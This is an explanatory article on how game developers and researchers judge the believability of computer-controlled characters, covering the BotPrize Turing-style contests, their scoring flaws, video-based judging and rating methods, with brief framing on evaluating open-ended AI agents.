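# How game developers test whether computer-controlled characters are believable, and what carries over to AI agents

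## What game developers have to judge in a computer-controlled character

Most video games contain non-player characters, or NPCs, which are characters controlled by software, such as shopkeepers, soldiers and companions who follow the player. A bot is software that plays in a role a human player could fill, such as an opponent in a shooting match. The two words overlap in everyday use, but the difference matters for testing. A tester can compare a bot with a human in the same role, but has no human player to compare with a shopkeeper.

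Developers have to decide, before a game goes on sale and often afterwards, whether its computer-controlled characters are good enough. A chess program is simple to check because it wins or loses. But when a customer knocks over a shelf, a shopkeeper character could respond in many acceptable ways, no list of them exists, and the player judges the result. People who evaluate AI systems face much the same difficulty with open-ended AI agents, which choose their own steps over a long task that has no complete list of right actions. An agent that spends a day rewriting a company's billing software can do the job well in many ways, and badly in some ways that nobody thought to rule out. Game developers have judged this kind of behaviour for decades, so their methods are an obvious place to look for help, although how much they help depends on what they measure.

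### How software produces the behaviour

The simplest way to control a guard in a stealth game, where the player tries to slip past enemies unseen, is a script, a fixed list of instructions such as walking to the gate, waiting and walking back. A finite state machine gives him a few modes, such as patrolling, investigating and chasing, with rules for switching between them, so a noise moves him from patrolling to investigating. According to *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006), nearly every game with any AI used some form of state machine, along with A*, a search algorithm for finding routes. A behaviour tree arranges decisions in a branching hierarchy, and each branch can use whatever decision rule suits it. A planner starts with a goal and a set of possible actions and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. Orkin's shooter F.E.A.R. used a planner. According to GDC Vault's summary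 of Orkin's conference talk, also called *Three States and a Plan*, when the player slams a door on a pursuing soldier, the soldier can re-plan and fire through the window or come in by another entrance. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a program learns by imitating recordings of human play or by trial, error and reward. Some recent characters also use a language model to generate their speech, and sometimes to make decisions, which creates additional testing problems.

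Developers have had a practical reason to prefer the older methods. *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013), written from inside the industry, noted that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI. Designers want authorial control, the ability to adjust a character until players get the intended experience. They describe that experience in words like "excitement" or "cool attitude", which nobody knows how to turn into a formula for a learning program to maximise. With a state machine, a developer can usually trace a bad action back to the rule that caused it. The character still needs testing, because a guard will meet more combinations of events than his author imagined, and fixing one fault can cause a subtler one elsewhere. Dill describes the work as a loop of testing the character, finding the worst problems, correcting them and testing again.

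### Two meanings of "believable"

The word developers and researchers use most often for a good character is "believable", and it covers two different things.

Player believability is the degree to which observers think a human is controlling the character. For example, a bot filling an empty place in an online shooter has player believability if the player it beats thinks they lost to another person. That player doesn't have to think the character is a living soldier.

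Character believability is the degree to which a character seems to be a living being with its own aims, whoever controls it. Bates, a computer scientist in Carnegie Mellon University's Oz Project, brought this idea from the arts into AI in *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994). He took it largely from Disney's animators, two of whom, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, had written that their drawings "appear to think and make decisions" and had called the result the illusion of life. A believable character in this sense gives that illusion, so the audience can suspend its disbelief. It need not be realistic. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) gives the example of Bugs Bunny. No one mistakes him for a real rabbit, but he has a personality and wants things, and his actions make sense. The Oz researchers' requirements for such a character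 included emotion, relationships with others, and drives that it pursues even when nobody is interacting with it.

Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues set a much higher bar in *Assessing Believability*. For them, character believability means that someone believes the character really is a living being, and they thought hardly any game of their time could aspire to that. Bates's definition is less demanding, since his audience knows it is watching a drawing. It is more useful for judging games, because players also know that the characters aren't real.

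A character can have either kind of believability without the other. In a shooting match, a player who hops on the spot and spins in circles while waiting for the action to start is obviously human, but behaves nothing like a soldier. The stealth guard may seem nervous and stubborn to a player who never suspects that a person is controlling it. Each test therefore has to target one kind. Tencé, Buche and colleagues (2010), in *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games*, chose the illusion of a human player, partly because players who know that a character is software may find fault with it for that reason alone. They accepted that, under this definition, only multiplayer games can contain believable characters, because only in those games can a player be unsure whether a person is controlling a character.

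The usual model for testing player believability is the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a clearer substitute for the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, adapted the test for video games. A judge plays a match with a bot and a confederate, a human included for comparison, and tries to pick out the human from the play alone. Hingston turned this into a contest, the BotPrize. He noted that passing would show only that a bot could appear human, which it might do without being intelligent.

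The evidence for either kind of believability is what observers think. As Mateas writes, "If the audience finds the agent believable, the agent is a success." A result is therefore always specific to an audience. Togelius and colleagues expect experienced players to recognize software-controlled characters more easily than novices do, because they know the game and have seen its characters' habits before.

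### Why winning is the wrong target

Much of the best-known work on AI in games aims to build software that wins. *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) classifies game AI by whether it plays to win or to create an experience, and by whether it takes a player's role or another role. AlphaGo and Deep Blue played to win in a player's role. Ellie, the player's companion in *The Last of Us*, helps create an experience in a non-player role. A companion who shot every enemy before the player had raised a gun would win the fights but ruin the game for the player.

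Hingston names two ways for a computer-controlled opponent to be bad. It can play at a superhuman level, which is frustrating to face, or it can behave so predictably that players exploit it. A human opponent would notice the exploitation and change tactics. Making a bot stronger worsens the frustration and doesn't reliably fix the predictability.

Developers carefully design how characters fail. *Framework for evaluating believability of non-player characters in games* (Hinkkanen, Kurhila and Pasanen, 2008) describes several standard techniques. An enemy misses with the first shot so that the player has time to react. The software adds a delay before each action to imitate human reaction time. Soldiers reload noisily or talk too loudly, which gives away their position before they come into view.

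Dill goes further and argues that the AI should cheat whenever cheating improves the player's experience. In his best example, the original *Warcraft*, the software waited a fixed time, then created attackers out of nothing just beyond the player's vision, and stopped when the player's defences were close to collapse. Good and bad players alike got a desperate battle that they narrowly won. In *Kohan 2*, a strategy game Dill worked on, the computer opponent had a random chance every 30 seconds or so of exploring a spot chosen because it held something valuable. Reviewers praised the game's AI without noticing the cheats, and some of the intelligence they described was a side effect of them. The cheating has to stay hidden, though, because players feel patronised if they work out that the enemy was holding back. Dill thought players had become much harder to fool since 1994.

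Developers want characters to seem intelligent, and a surprising amount of that impression comes from the players themselves. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues report in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques* that the enemy marines in *Half-Life* shouted "cover me!" at random while each acted independently, and that players often took this for skilful teamwork. Hinkkanen and colleagues report that enemies in the same game sometimes failed to find an escape route from a grenade. The programmers couldn't locate the bug, so they made the characters duck and cover whenever it occurred, and players liked how human this seemed.

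Players stop giving a character the benefit of the doubt when it walks into a wall or ignores somebody who is shooting at it, which Dill calls "artificial stupidity". Sophisticated reasoning behind the action doesn't help, because players see only the action. Even behavior that accurately imitates people can look like a fault. People change their minds all the time, but a character that turns round halfway down a corridor tends to look broken. *Creatures*, a game about raising artificial animals, showed a puzzled icon at such moments so that players would read the change as deliberate.

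### Four questions about one guard

An evaluator has to find out whether a character is convincing, whether it is enjoyable to meet, whether players can break it, and whether it holds up once the game is on sale. The stealth guard shows why a good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply good answers to the rest.

Suppose a guard walks a route past a warehouse, mutters about the cold, stops at a sound and goes to look with his torch raised. Most people would find him convincing, at least until he walks over a dead colleague without noticing, a failure that Hinkkanen and colleagues mention. The evaluator can ask someone playing in the same match to judge the character (first-person assessment), or ask someone who only watches the play, usually on video (third-person assessment). Third-person assessment is often easier to arrange for the guard. A proxy measure takes less effort. It is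 an easily computed quantity that stands in for the judgement, such as how closely the guard's walking speed matches a human's.

A convincing guard may be miserable to play against. If he sees as well as an alert human and raises the alarm at the first glimpse of an intruder, as a real guard would, the player has to keep reloading saved games. Togelius and colleagues warn that assessing believability is not the same as assessing enjoyment, and that the relation between them is complicated. Stealth games also have to give players information that real guards never would. Paul Neurath, whose studio made *Thief: The Dark Project* (1998), recalled in an interview reported by the trade site Game Developer that the team had to show players clearly how visible they were. Players also need patrol routes they can plan around, which they can't do if a guard wanders as freely as a person, but a guard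 who repeats his route to the second soon becomes dull. Developers settle such matters in playtests, where people from the intended audience play an unfinished game while developers observe and question them. The makers of the shooter *Halo* used playtests to judge how intelligent the game's enemies seemed.

Suppose the developers weaken the guard's eyesight, add a visibility meter, and find that playtesters now enjoy him. Then one player discovers that he cannot climb, so she stands on a crate and throws bottles at him until he falls over. This is an exploit, a way to gain an advantage by using behaviour that the designers did not intend. Every earlier test may have missed it, because people trying to sneak past a guard have no reason to stand on a crate in front of him. Characters often seem believable only while players behave as expected. *Cognitive Intervention and Reconciliation* points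 out that the pizza-shop owner in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* is acceptable while the player orders and pays. If the player beats him to steal his cash, he neither runs away nor calls for help, according to *What Do You Mean by Believable Characters?*. That paper adopts a definition by Lee and Heeter (2008), in which believability depends on the gap between the character players expect and the one they experience. The owner looks like a person, so players expect him to react like one. A tester looking for exploits would care far more about the crate, because it removes the challenge from the whole warehouse, while the owner's failure gains the player little beyond some easy money.

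After release, many more people play the game, and they play it for longer. A trick hardly matters when only three testers know it, but once someone posts a video of it, a large share of players may use it instead of ever sneaking past the guard. A muttered line about the cold that charmed people in a two-hour session can annoy them by the fortieth hour. Developers can't sit beside all these players, so they rely on telemetry, which automatically records what happens in play, such as positions, deaths, choices and quitting times. They can see from it that hundreds of guards are dying beside the same crate, or that many people stop playing at the warehouse. It is much harder to tell from the records whether those people gave up in frustration or just stopped for the night.

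## Running a Turing-style contest inside a live game

The most direct way to test whether a bot can pass for a human is to put it in a match with people and ask them whether it was human. The BotPrize did this every year from 2008 to 2012, and once more in 2014. It always used Unreal Tournament 2004, a fast shooting game that people and outside programs can play together, but the organisers changed the rules several times. In 2012 two bots won the main prize with higher ratings than the average human player, and the press declared that they had passed the Turing test.

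### The 2008 contest

In Hingston's first contest, each match was a ten-minute deathmatch between a judge, a confederate and a bot, who all fought each other and scored points for kills. There were five of each, and over five rounds every judge met every confederate and every bot once. After each match, the judge rated both opponents from 1 (a bot that was not very humanlike) to 5 (a human). Hingston reports these ratings as 0 to 4, so an average of 4 means that every judge rated the player as human.

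To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges. Hingston based this threshold on what a human could score. In the usual Turing test, the interrogator has to name one of the two as the machine, so a human paired with another human could expect to pass only half the time. A BotPrize judge could call both opponents human, or neither, so a human could in principle score 100%. Hingston lowered the threshold from there to 80% to allow for judges' mistakes. The makers of a bot that passed would win A$7,000, and if none passed, the makers of the most humanlike bot would win A$2,000.

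Hingston also removed clues that had nothing to do with how someone plays. Each player got a random name such as "player265" and the same body as everyone else. Hingston turned chat off because a few typed words would have exposed a bot, and the event would have become a chatbot contest. Weapons did only 20% of their normal damage, which gave judges longer to watch an opponent before one of them died. The bots received data messages ("another player is visible", "you have hit a wall") instead of pictures. They also got a network of navigation points, which are marked spots on the map that a program can use to plan routes. Hingston considered withholding the network so that bots would have to learn the map, but potential entrants thought this would make the contest too hard to enter.

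The confederates were male computer science students aged 18 to 25 who were reasonably good players but not experts. They competed for their own small cash prize, so they were trying to win the match and had no reason to act human. Choosing non-experts mostly avoided the problem that expert humans can look like machines. Because the confederates were similar, the bots only had to resemble one fairly narrow kind of player, which their makers knew in advance.

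One of the controls misled a judge. The game has a special move that makes a player invisible, but the contest software apparently kept showing the floating name tag above the invisible player's head. A judge who used the move noticed that an opponent was still tracking him and concluded that the opponent was a bot. The opponent was a human who could probably see the name tag.

None of the bots passed. AMIS, written by students in Prague, and ISC, from a university in Singapore, each got the top rating from two judges, and a bot called ICE got it from one. All five humans had higher average ratings than all five bots, but the lowest human average, 2.8, was not much above the highest bot average, 2.4 for AMIS. Two of the humans would also have failed the test. ISC made the most kills of any player, human or bot, but came eighth out of ten for humanness. Among these players at least, skill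 and humanness were not closely related. Hingston thought there was too little data for a proper statistical analysis, which seems right given 50 ratings from five judges.

### What gave the bots away

The judges wrote comments on their opponents, and Hingston sorted these into categories and compared them with the players' real identities. Every opponent the judges described as failing to dodge, getting stuck in corners or seeming reluctant to fight was a bot. Those they described as aggressive, tactically skilled or adapting to the judge were nearly always human. One judge, John Weise, discovered a trick specific to the map that let him escape from bots, but the humans worked out the trick and found a way to counter it.

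Judges did worse when they relied on skill, predictability or a general impression that someone moved like a machine. A confederate who "ran in perfect circles" around a judge lost marks for it. One judge found another confederate too fast and perfect, and a second judge thought the same player seemed automated. David Fogel, an AI researcher and the only judge who didn't play such games much, beat one opponent and reasoned that it couldn't be human, since any human should beat him. He was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to mistake a beginner for a bot.

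Several bot makers took advantage of these habits. The AMIS team first tried to build the strongest possible deathmatch player, then deliberately made it worse, so that it would sometimes stop moving in the middle of a fight or fail to jump out of the way. Most teams added some randomness. These tricks are easy to add, and Hingston found that they confused the judges most. A few of the judges' comments are less informative than they look, because many of the complaints about jumping on the spot concerned a single bot that had acquired a bug during last-minute tuning.

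The 2009 contest kept the format and added altered weapons meant to expose bots. One froze its victim to the floor for 30 seconds. To take advantage of this, a player had to realise that the victim couldn't move and switch to an ordinary weapon to kill him. Humans learned this easily. Each bot fooled one judge, though not the same one. Every confederate again had a higher average rating than every bot.

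### Voting with a gun

The format worked by then, but it was laborious to run because the organisers needed separate rooms, synchronised rounds and a pause after each match to collect verdicts. In *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots*, Hingston (2010) proposed making the judging part of the game. Every human would play and judge at the same time, giving verdicts by shooting.

The contest software changed one weapon, the Link Gun, which has two firing modes. The primary mode was for shooting bots. If it hit a bot, the bot died at once and the shooter gained 10 points, compared with 1 for a normal kill. If it hit a human, the shooter died instead and lost 10 points. The alternate mode was for shooting humans, with the outcomes reversed. Each player could use the gun only once on each opponent, since otherwise they could guess, see who died and then use the right mode. Both modes looked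 and sounded the same to bystanders, so nobody could learn whether an opponent was a bot by watching someone else's shot.

A server could now run all day and record the verdicts by itself. Hingston also dropped some earlier restrictions because they hadn't seemed to affect the results, so map and weapon hints returned and players got ordinary first names, which are easier to remember than numbers. The new design also let bots learn from the votes, because the game notified a bot when someone shot it. Hingston described a demonstration bot that would count how often players took it for a human, then randomly mutate its rules and mix them with those of the most successful bot in its group. Bots could use the gun too, so the same match could test how well programs detect other programs, which matters to companies that want to keep bots out of online games.

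The score changed along with the procedure, and from 2010 the contest used the humanness rating, which is the share of judgements of a player that were "human". *Botprize 2010*, a set of slides by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen of the University of Texas, reports that the best bot that year scored 31.8%. Their team's bot came second with 27.3%. All seven human entries still scored higher than every bot, ranging from 35.5% to 80%, but only two were above 50%.

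The organisers later made the gun harmless. Under the new rule, which TechRaptor dates to 2011, a shot only attached a "BOT" or "HUMAN" label that the shooter could see and change as often as they liked. Players could now record a hunch early and correct it later, which looks like a clear improvement. Under the 2010 rule, an unsure player had good reason not to shoot, so doubtful cases may have gone unrecorded. Under that rule, players also found out immediately whether they had been right, and could use that knowledge on the next opponent.

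### How the two winners of 2012 worked

In 2012 MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2%. *MirrorBot* (2013), his paper on the bot, calls this a record for the contest. UT^2, from the Texas team, scored 51.9%, and the next bot scored 36.0%. The two winners used quite different methods.

Most of the time, MirrorBot ran a conventional program for moving, collecting weapons and fighting, modified to hide the obvious signs of a bot. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, by Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, describes how it aimed for random spots near each navigation point rather than running exactly from one point to the next. It also looked towards the point after next, so it seemed to anticipate corners.

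MirrorBot's more original feature was copying opponents who weren't attacking it. It treated every opponent as peaceful until that player shot directly at it with a weapon that could do damage. The Link Gun did no damage, so using it didn't count as an attack. While an opponent stayed peaceful, MirrorBot recorded their aiming, steps, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon, and copied each move after a short delay, about as long as a human needs to see something. If the person stepped forward, the bot stepped back to keep the distance constant. Somebody who stands in the middle of a deathmatch without fighting is quite likely to be a judge having a closer look. The judge then saw an opponent who seemed to be responding to them, with movements that were human because they were the judge's own. Polceanu told TechRaptor that the bot was "borrowing" the other player's humanness. The method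 depended on meeting people who behaved like judges, and a mirroring bot later did worse in ordinary play.

UT^2 relied on recordings and on evolution. In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe a list of behaviours in order of priority, from getting unstuck to looking around. At each moment the bot used the first one that fit the situation. In a fight, a neural network chose the bot's movements. The team produced it by neuroevolution, which means that they started with many networks, let them fight, kept and varied the better ones, and repeated this over many generations. Networks were better if they dealt more damage, took less damage and bumped into fewer walls.

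None of these goals requires acting like a human, and a bot that evolves only to win will end up with perfect aim, so the team added humanlike limits. UT^2's aim got worse when it moved fast or shot from far away, and it couldn't choose certain silly-looking actions, such as backing into a wall. The bot then evolved to fight as well as it could within those limits. Schrum explained in UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* that the bot could also keep chasing one particular enemy, because people often do this even when it doesn't help them.

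UT^2 navigated using recordings of people moving through the same maps. To get unstuck or explore, it followed a recorded path that started nearby, or used ordinary route-finding if no recording fitted. The 2010 version had used the recordings only to get unstuck, and Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *UT^2* that they later expanded this role. Getting stuck had been one of the most reliable clues in 2008 that a player was a bot, and the team's tests showed that UT^2 got stuck less often with the recordings. UT^2 also imitated human players by pretending to take part in the judging.

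### Whether they passed

There are good reasons to doubt both the university's announcement that the bots had passed the Turing test and the statement by Risto Miikkulainen, who led the Texas team, that the result was "not a fluke".

The ratings were based on few judgements. UT^2 received 14 "human" verdicts out of 27, and MirrorBot received 12 out of 23. With one fewer "human" verdict each, they would have scored 48.1% and 47.8%, and nobody would have won the main prize. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about a third to about 70% for both bots. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the verdicts as independent when they came from a handful of judges. UT^2 had won a warm-up contest shortly before, which is decent evidence that it was better than most other bots, but not that its true rate was above any particular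 threshold.

The 50% line is a bigger problem, because BotPrize judges could call every player a bot. The line makes sense when a judge must pick one of two players as the human, since a bot picked half the time is then doing as well as the person. But if BotPrize judges couldn't tell bots from people and said "human" at random 40% of the time, every player would score about 40%, and even a perfect imitation would fail. If they said "human" 60% of the time, every bot would pass. Miikkulainen described 50% as the goal from the start, but the 2008 mark was four judges in five, for this reason.

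The human scores show how suspicious the 2012 judges were. New Atlas' *More human than human* gives an average of 41.4% for the four human players. The top score was 53.3% and only two players scored above 50%, so the other two must have averaged about 30%, less than the third-placed bot. Gizmodo complained at the time that the humans should have scored 100%. That was too much to expect of judges who had to fight while judging, but Gizmodo was right that something had gone wrong on the human side.

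In the 2008 contest, the judges gave the top rating to humans 17 times out of 25 and to bots 5 times out of 25. The table compares this with the average ratings from the 2010 and 2012 contests. The last column gives the expected share of correct verdicts if the judges had rated equal numbers of humans and bots.

| Contest | Humans judged "human" | Bots judged "human" | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
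| 2008 | 68% | 20% | 74% |
| 2010 | 50% | 22% | 64% |
| 2012 | 41% | 34% | 54% |

By 2012 the judges were barely more accurate than chance. The bots had improved, but that accounts for only about a third of the drop in accuracy since 2008. The rest came from judges calling real people bots more often. Better bots may well have caused some of that, since people become suspicious of everyone once the fakes are good. The new voting procedure could also have caused it, and we can't separate the two effects from these figures.

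Judges called MirrorBot, one of the two winners, human 52% of the time, and called the human players human 41% of the time. If judges couldn't distinguish the bot from people, the two rates should be about equal. Taken at face value, the gap means that judges could tell them apart but had the labels the wrong way round. A judge who knew this could have done better than chance by betting that the more humanlike player was the bot. Being "more human than human" is therefore a different result from passing, and arguably a failure.

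But the sample is too small to establish even that. If the true rate for MirrorBot had been 41.4%, the same as for the humans, it would still have received at least 12 "human" verdicts out of 23 about one time in five. So the 2012 result is compatible with MirrorBot seeming as human as the human players, noticeably more human, or noticeably less human. The contest does show that both winners were far harder to spot than the bots of 2008, which is an achievement, though a smaller one than the headlines claimed.

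### Votes on video in 2014

No contest took place in 2013. The next one was in 2014, and Conscious-Robots' *Call for Competitors* (2014) still set the aim as a bot that nobody could distinguish from a human player. This time the organisers added a second kind of vote. People recruited online watched video clips of the matches and judged the players, which they could do without having to fight at the same time. Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, in *Optimising Humanness*, give the formula for the final score:

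H = 0.5 × FPA + 0.5 × TPA

MirrorBot entered again unchanged. It scored 20.2% from the players (first-person assessment, or FPA) and 73.3% from the viewers (third-person assessment, or TPA), for a combined score of 46.7%. That was the best score for a bot and the second best overall.

| Player | Live score | Video score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenija (human) | 17.1% | 82.4% | 49.7% |
| MirrorBot | 20.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
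| Player (human) | 19.3% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| tmchojo (human) | 17.8% | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| NizorBot | 11.8% | 70.6% | 41.2% |
| BotTracker | 20.1% | 59.1% | 39.6% |
| CCBot | 6.2% | 70.6% | 38.4% |
| Juan CVC (human) | 12.4% | 61.9% | 37.1% |
| OvGUBot | 10.5% | 60.9% | 35.7% |
| ADANN | 8.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

No human reached 50%. Polceanu and colleagues, who published these scores, argue that bots should be compared with humans judged under the same conditions, not held to a fixed mark. They have an interest in saying so, since MirrorBot had just missed the mark, but the table supports them. Every player would have failed by a wide margin on the live scores alone, while nine of the ten, including five of the six bots, would have passed on the video scores alone. The map also mattered, because on one with low gravity the players spent most of their time gliding through the air, and even the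 humans looked like bots.

The formula gave the two kinds of vote equal weight, but the viewers' scores decided most of the ranking because they were much more spread out. CCBot had the lowest score from the live players but still finished ahead of a human whose score from them was twice as high. On the live players' scores alone, MirrorBot and BotTracker ranked above all four humans.

NizorBot, the runner-up among the bots, began as a set of rules based on the play of an expert who had competed internationally. Its makers then tuned 26 numbers, such as its preference for each weapon and how much health it would risk, using both an evolutionary algorithm and human judgement. Candidate versions fought one of the game's standard bots at its highest difficulty. The program paused periodically so that an expert could watch a video of the best candidate and mark the features that looked human,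 which the algorithm then kept unchanged.

Mora and colleagues later combined the two bots in two ways. One hybrid added MirrorBot's movement and mirroring to NizorBot's decision rules, and the other gave NizorBot only MirrorBot's movement. They also made an evolved version of MirrorBot that fought more aggressively, since the original sometimes circled an opponent when a human would have attacked. They tested these three bots and the two originals online, where 61 volunteers watched seven 20-second clips. Each bot appeared in two clips, so it could be voted human at most 122 times.

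NizorBot came first with 57 votes, or 46.7%. The evolved MirrorBot got 53, the first hybrid 51, the original MirrorBot 47 and the second hybrid 46. Mora and colleagues concluded that evolution had improved MirrorBot, but its six-vote lead over the original could easily be luck, especially since there were only two short clips of each bot. They gave no scores for the humans in the clips, so we can't tell whether 46.7% is close to a human score. The original MirrorBot scored 38.5% in this test, compared with 73.3% among the 2014 video viewers.

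## Judging recorded play and setting a pass mark

The 2014 BotPrize used video viewers as well as live judges, and many studies of game characters rely on such observers alone. Togelius and colleagues argue that observers will often judge more accurately than players can, because observers can give the character their full attention. A player partly influences how an opponent behaves, and losing can bias the player's judgement. They mention Garry Kasparov, who complained after losing to Deep Blue in 1997 that the program had played in a suspiciously human way. They also point out that judging from inside a match takes at least two players, so it can't be done in the standard version of *Super Mario Bros.*, where one person controls the only player character.

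Laird and Duchi had already used video in *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*. While working on military simulations, they had found that participants were poor judges of the characters, because they had their own task to do and saw only the small part of a character's behaviour that happened in front of them. Laird and Duchi therefore recorded matches from the bot's viewpoint, so that judges saw everything it did and what it could see at the time.

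Togelius and colleagues offered their claim about accuracy as a hypothesis and didn't test it by having players and observers judge the same matches. The 2014 BotPrize came closer to such a test. Neither group did well in it, as players and video viewers both gave humans an average score only about four points above the bots'.

Observers also can't test a character themselves. In the 2008 BotPrize, one judge exposed bots by using a trick for escaping from them. A viewer sees such a test only if someone in the video happens to try it. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) let judges pause and replay the clips, but note that the judges couldn't block a character's path to see how it would react. They chose video partly because a live test needs a judge and a human player at the same time, which is hard to arrange for hundreds of judgements. Video probably makes a character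 seem more believable than it is if it copes with ordinary situations but fails in strange ones. An organiser could reduce this bias by filming someone who deliberately provokes the character, though that person has to guess in advance what the judges would have tried.

The game also has to let players act in ways that help judges tell humans from bots. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, point out that even random choices are a legitimate strategy in rock-paper-scissors, so watching more rounds won't reveal much. A game with more freedom of action makes a humanlike bot harder to build but easier to judge.

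### Two experiments with Quake II

Laird and Duchi wanted to know which features make a bot look human. They built one for the shooting game *Quake II* with four adjustable settings: decision time, aggressiveness, number of tactics and aiming skill. Testing every combination would have required 135 bots, so they changed one setting at a time and made 11. Each bot played against the same human expert for three minutes, as did five people ranging from novices to experienced players. Eight judges then watched tapes of the games, with three judges to a tape. They rated each player's skill and humanness from 1 to 10 and judged whether the player was a human or a computer.

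The judges were right about humans 16 times out of 18 and about bots 27 times out of 48. They said "human" 89% of the time for people and 44% of the time for bots, so they could tell the two groups apart fairly well. Their accuracy on bots alone is close to chance, and someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the bots had passed.

Decision time and aim had the clearest effects. Of the decision times tested, a tenth of a second, which was Laird and Duchi's estimate for a human, got the best humanness rating, 6.3. The rating fell to 5.0 when the bot decided as fast as the computer allowed, about four times faster. It also fell when the bot was much slower, because the bot started crashing into walls. At the best aiming level, the bot used exact distances and speeds, which a human wouldn't know, to fire at the spot where its enemy would be when the shot arrived. This raised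 its skill rating from 5.7 at the middle level to 8.0, but lowered its humanness rating from 6.7 to 5.0. These ratings come from very few judges, and Laird and Duchi call the work a pilot study. The bot that took half a second per decision got a higher humanness rating (4.3) than the one that took a quarter of a second (2.6), and this difference is probably noise.

Gorman, Thurau and colleagues (2006), in *Believability Testing and Bayesian Imitation in Interactive Computer Games*, used the same game for a more careful survey. They tested whether a bot trained on recordings of people looked more human than a conventional bot. Respondents saw 15 groups of three clips, each about 20 seconds long, and rated every clip from 1 (human) to 5 (artificial). Any clip could show a human, the imitating bot or a well-regarded conventional bot called Gladiator. The clips in a group showed similar play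 so that respondents could compare them.

Much of the team's work went into removing accidental clues. A program gave all players the same appearance and deleted their names. The team randomized the order of the clips, and also the file names in case someone looked for hints in the web page's code. If an imitating bot had learned from the human recording shown beside it, a respondent could notice two nearly identical clips and work out that the third showed the conventional bot. The team therefore trained most of the imitating bots on recordings that were not in the survey.

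They summarised the answers in a believability index. For each answer they calculated

(e / ē) × (5 − r) / 4

where r is the rating, e is the respondent's experience with shooting games from 1 to 5, and ē is the average experience of all respondents. The index is the average of these values over all respondents and all clips of one type. It would be 1 if everybody was sure that the clips showed humans and 0 if everybody was sure that they showed bots. An answer from someone who played daily counted five times as much as one from someone who had never played.

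Across 900 ratings from 20 people, the index was 0.69 for humans, 0.69 for the imitating bot and 0.36 for Gladiator. This is good evidence that imitation helped, but weaker evidence that the bot was as humanlike as a person, partly because the clips contained no combat, which one respondent pointed out left fewer chances to spot a bot. Gorman and colleagues describe 0.69 as the bot being taken for human 69% of the time, but "don't know" counts as 0.5, so a clip would score 0.5 if everyone answered "don't know". They also published a "confidence index", which is the respondents' average experience divided by the maximum and so doesn't account for how many people responded.

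### Yes or no, a rating or a running verdict

Gorman's respondents could have answered a yes-or-no question, which is simpler and makes answers easy to compare between people. The results would still depend on how suspicious each judge is, and letting judges answer "undecided" adds another difficulty. Togelius and colleagues offered that option in 2010, when 60 visitors to the Asia Game Show in Hong Kong watched clips of Mario played by five bots and one person. The person received 22 votes for "human" and 32 for "computer", so most judges who decided took the person for a machine. The best bot, REALM, received 17 and 30, with 13 judges undecided. Which of the two seemed more human therefore depends on whether we compare "human" votes or "computer" votes.

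*Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (Yuda, Kamei and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey about a fighting game that included a "not sure" option. Of the 14 observers' answers, 37% were correct, 41% were wrong and 22% were "not sure". In one match, both fighters were identical computer-controlled characters, yet 43% of the observers recognised one as a computer and 29% recognised the other, a difference of only two people.

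A rating scale collects more information from each judge because it separates faint doubt from certainty. It also suits characters that have no human equivalent. *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025) describes an experiment in which 102 volunteers from the publisher Ubisoft's pool of players watched four videos from a military shooter and rated the NPCs' intelligence and believability. According to Togelius and colleagues, the weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently, so one judge's 7 may express the same impression as another's 5. Averages also treat the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which judges may not intend.

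In *Studying Believability Assessment in Racing Games*, Pacheco, Tokarchuk and Perez-Liebana (2018) tested whether such choices matter. They asked judges about recorded play in two racing games and varied the form of the questions, for instance using rankings instead of yes-or-no answers. The results changed with the questionnaire, so two studies that use different questions may disagree even if their bots are equally believable.

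All of these methods produce one verdict per clip, so a developer can't tell when the character stopped seeming human. Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues tried to solve this with continuous annotation in *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment*. Participants played two one-minute rounds of a simple shooting game against opponents that behaved differently. After each round, they watched a replay and marked, moment by moment, how humanlike the opponent seemed. Some could mark the opponent only as believable or not, while others moved a line up or down without limit. At the end, everyone said which opponent had been more believable overall.

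The running yes-or-no marks agreed well with these final choices. The correlation between choosing an opponent and having marked more of its moments as believable was 0.74, compared with −0.11 for the movable line. But only 27 participants gave usable data, 16 with the yes-or-no marks and 11 with the line, and the marks probably did better partly because they resembled the final question more closely. The method is most useful for finding the seconds when a character stops seeming believable, and it doesn't give a better overall score.

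### Choosing between two videos

Many recent studies show the judge two clips and ask which looks more human. The judge then doesn't have to decide what deserves a 7 on a rating scale. A general suspicion that players are bots also matters less, because a judge who thinks both players are probably bots can still say which is more convincing.

*The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship* (Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest of this kind. Three bots, a novice human and an expert human played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.*, and 73 judges each compared two random pairs of clips, which lasted about a minute on average. Instead of choosing one player, judges could answer that both were equally humanlike or that neither was, and about a quarter of the comparisons ended that way.

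| Player | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| VLS (bot) | 68 | 34 | 50% |
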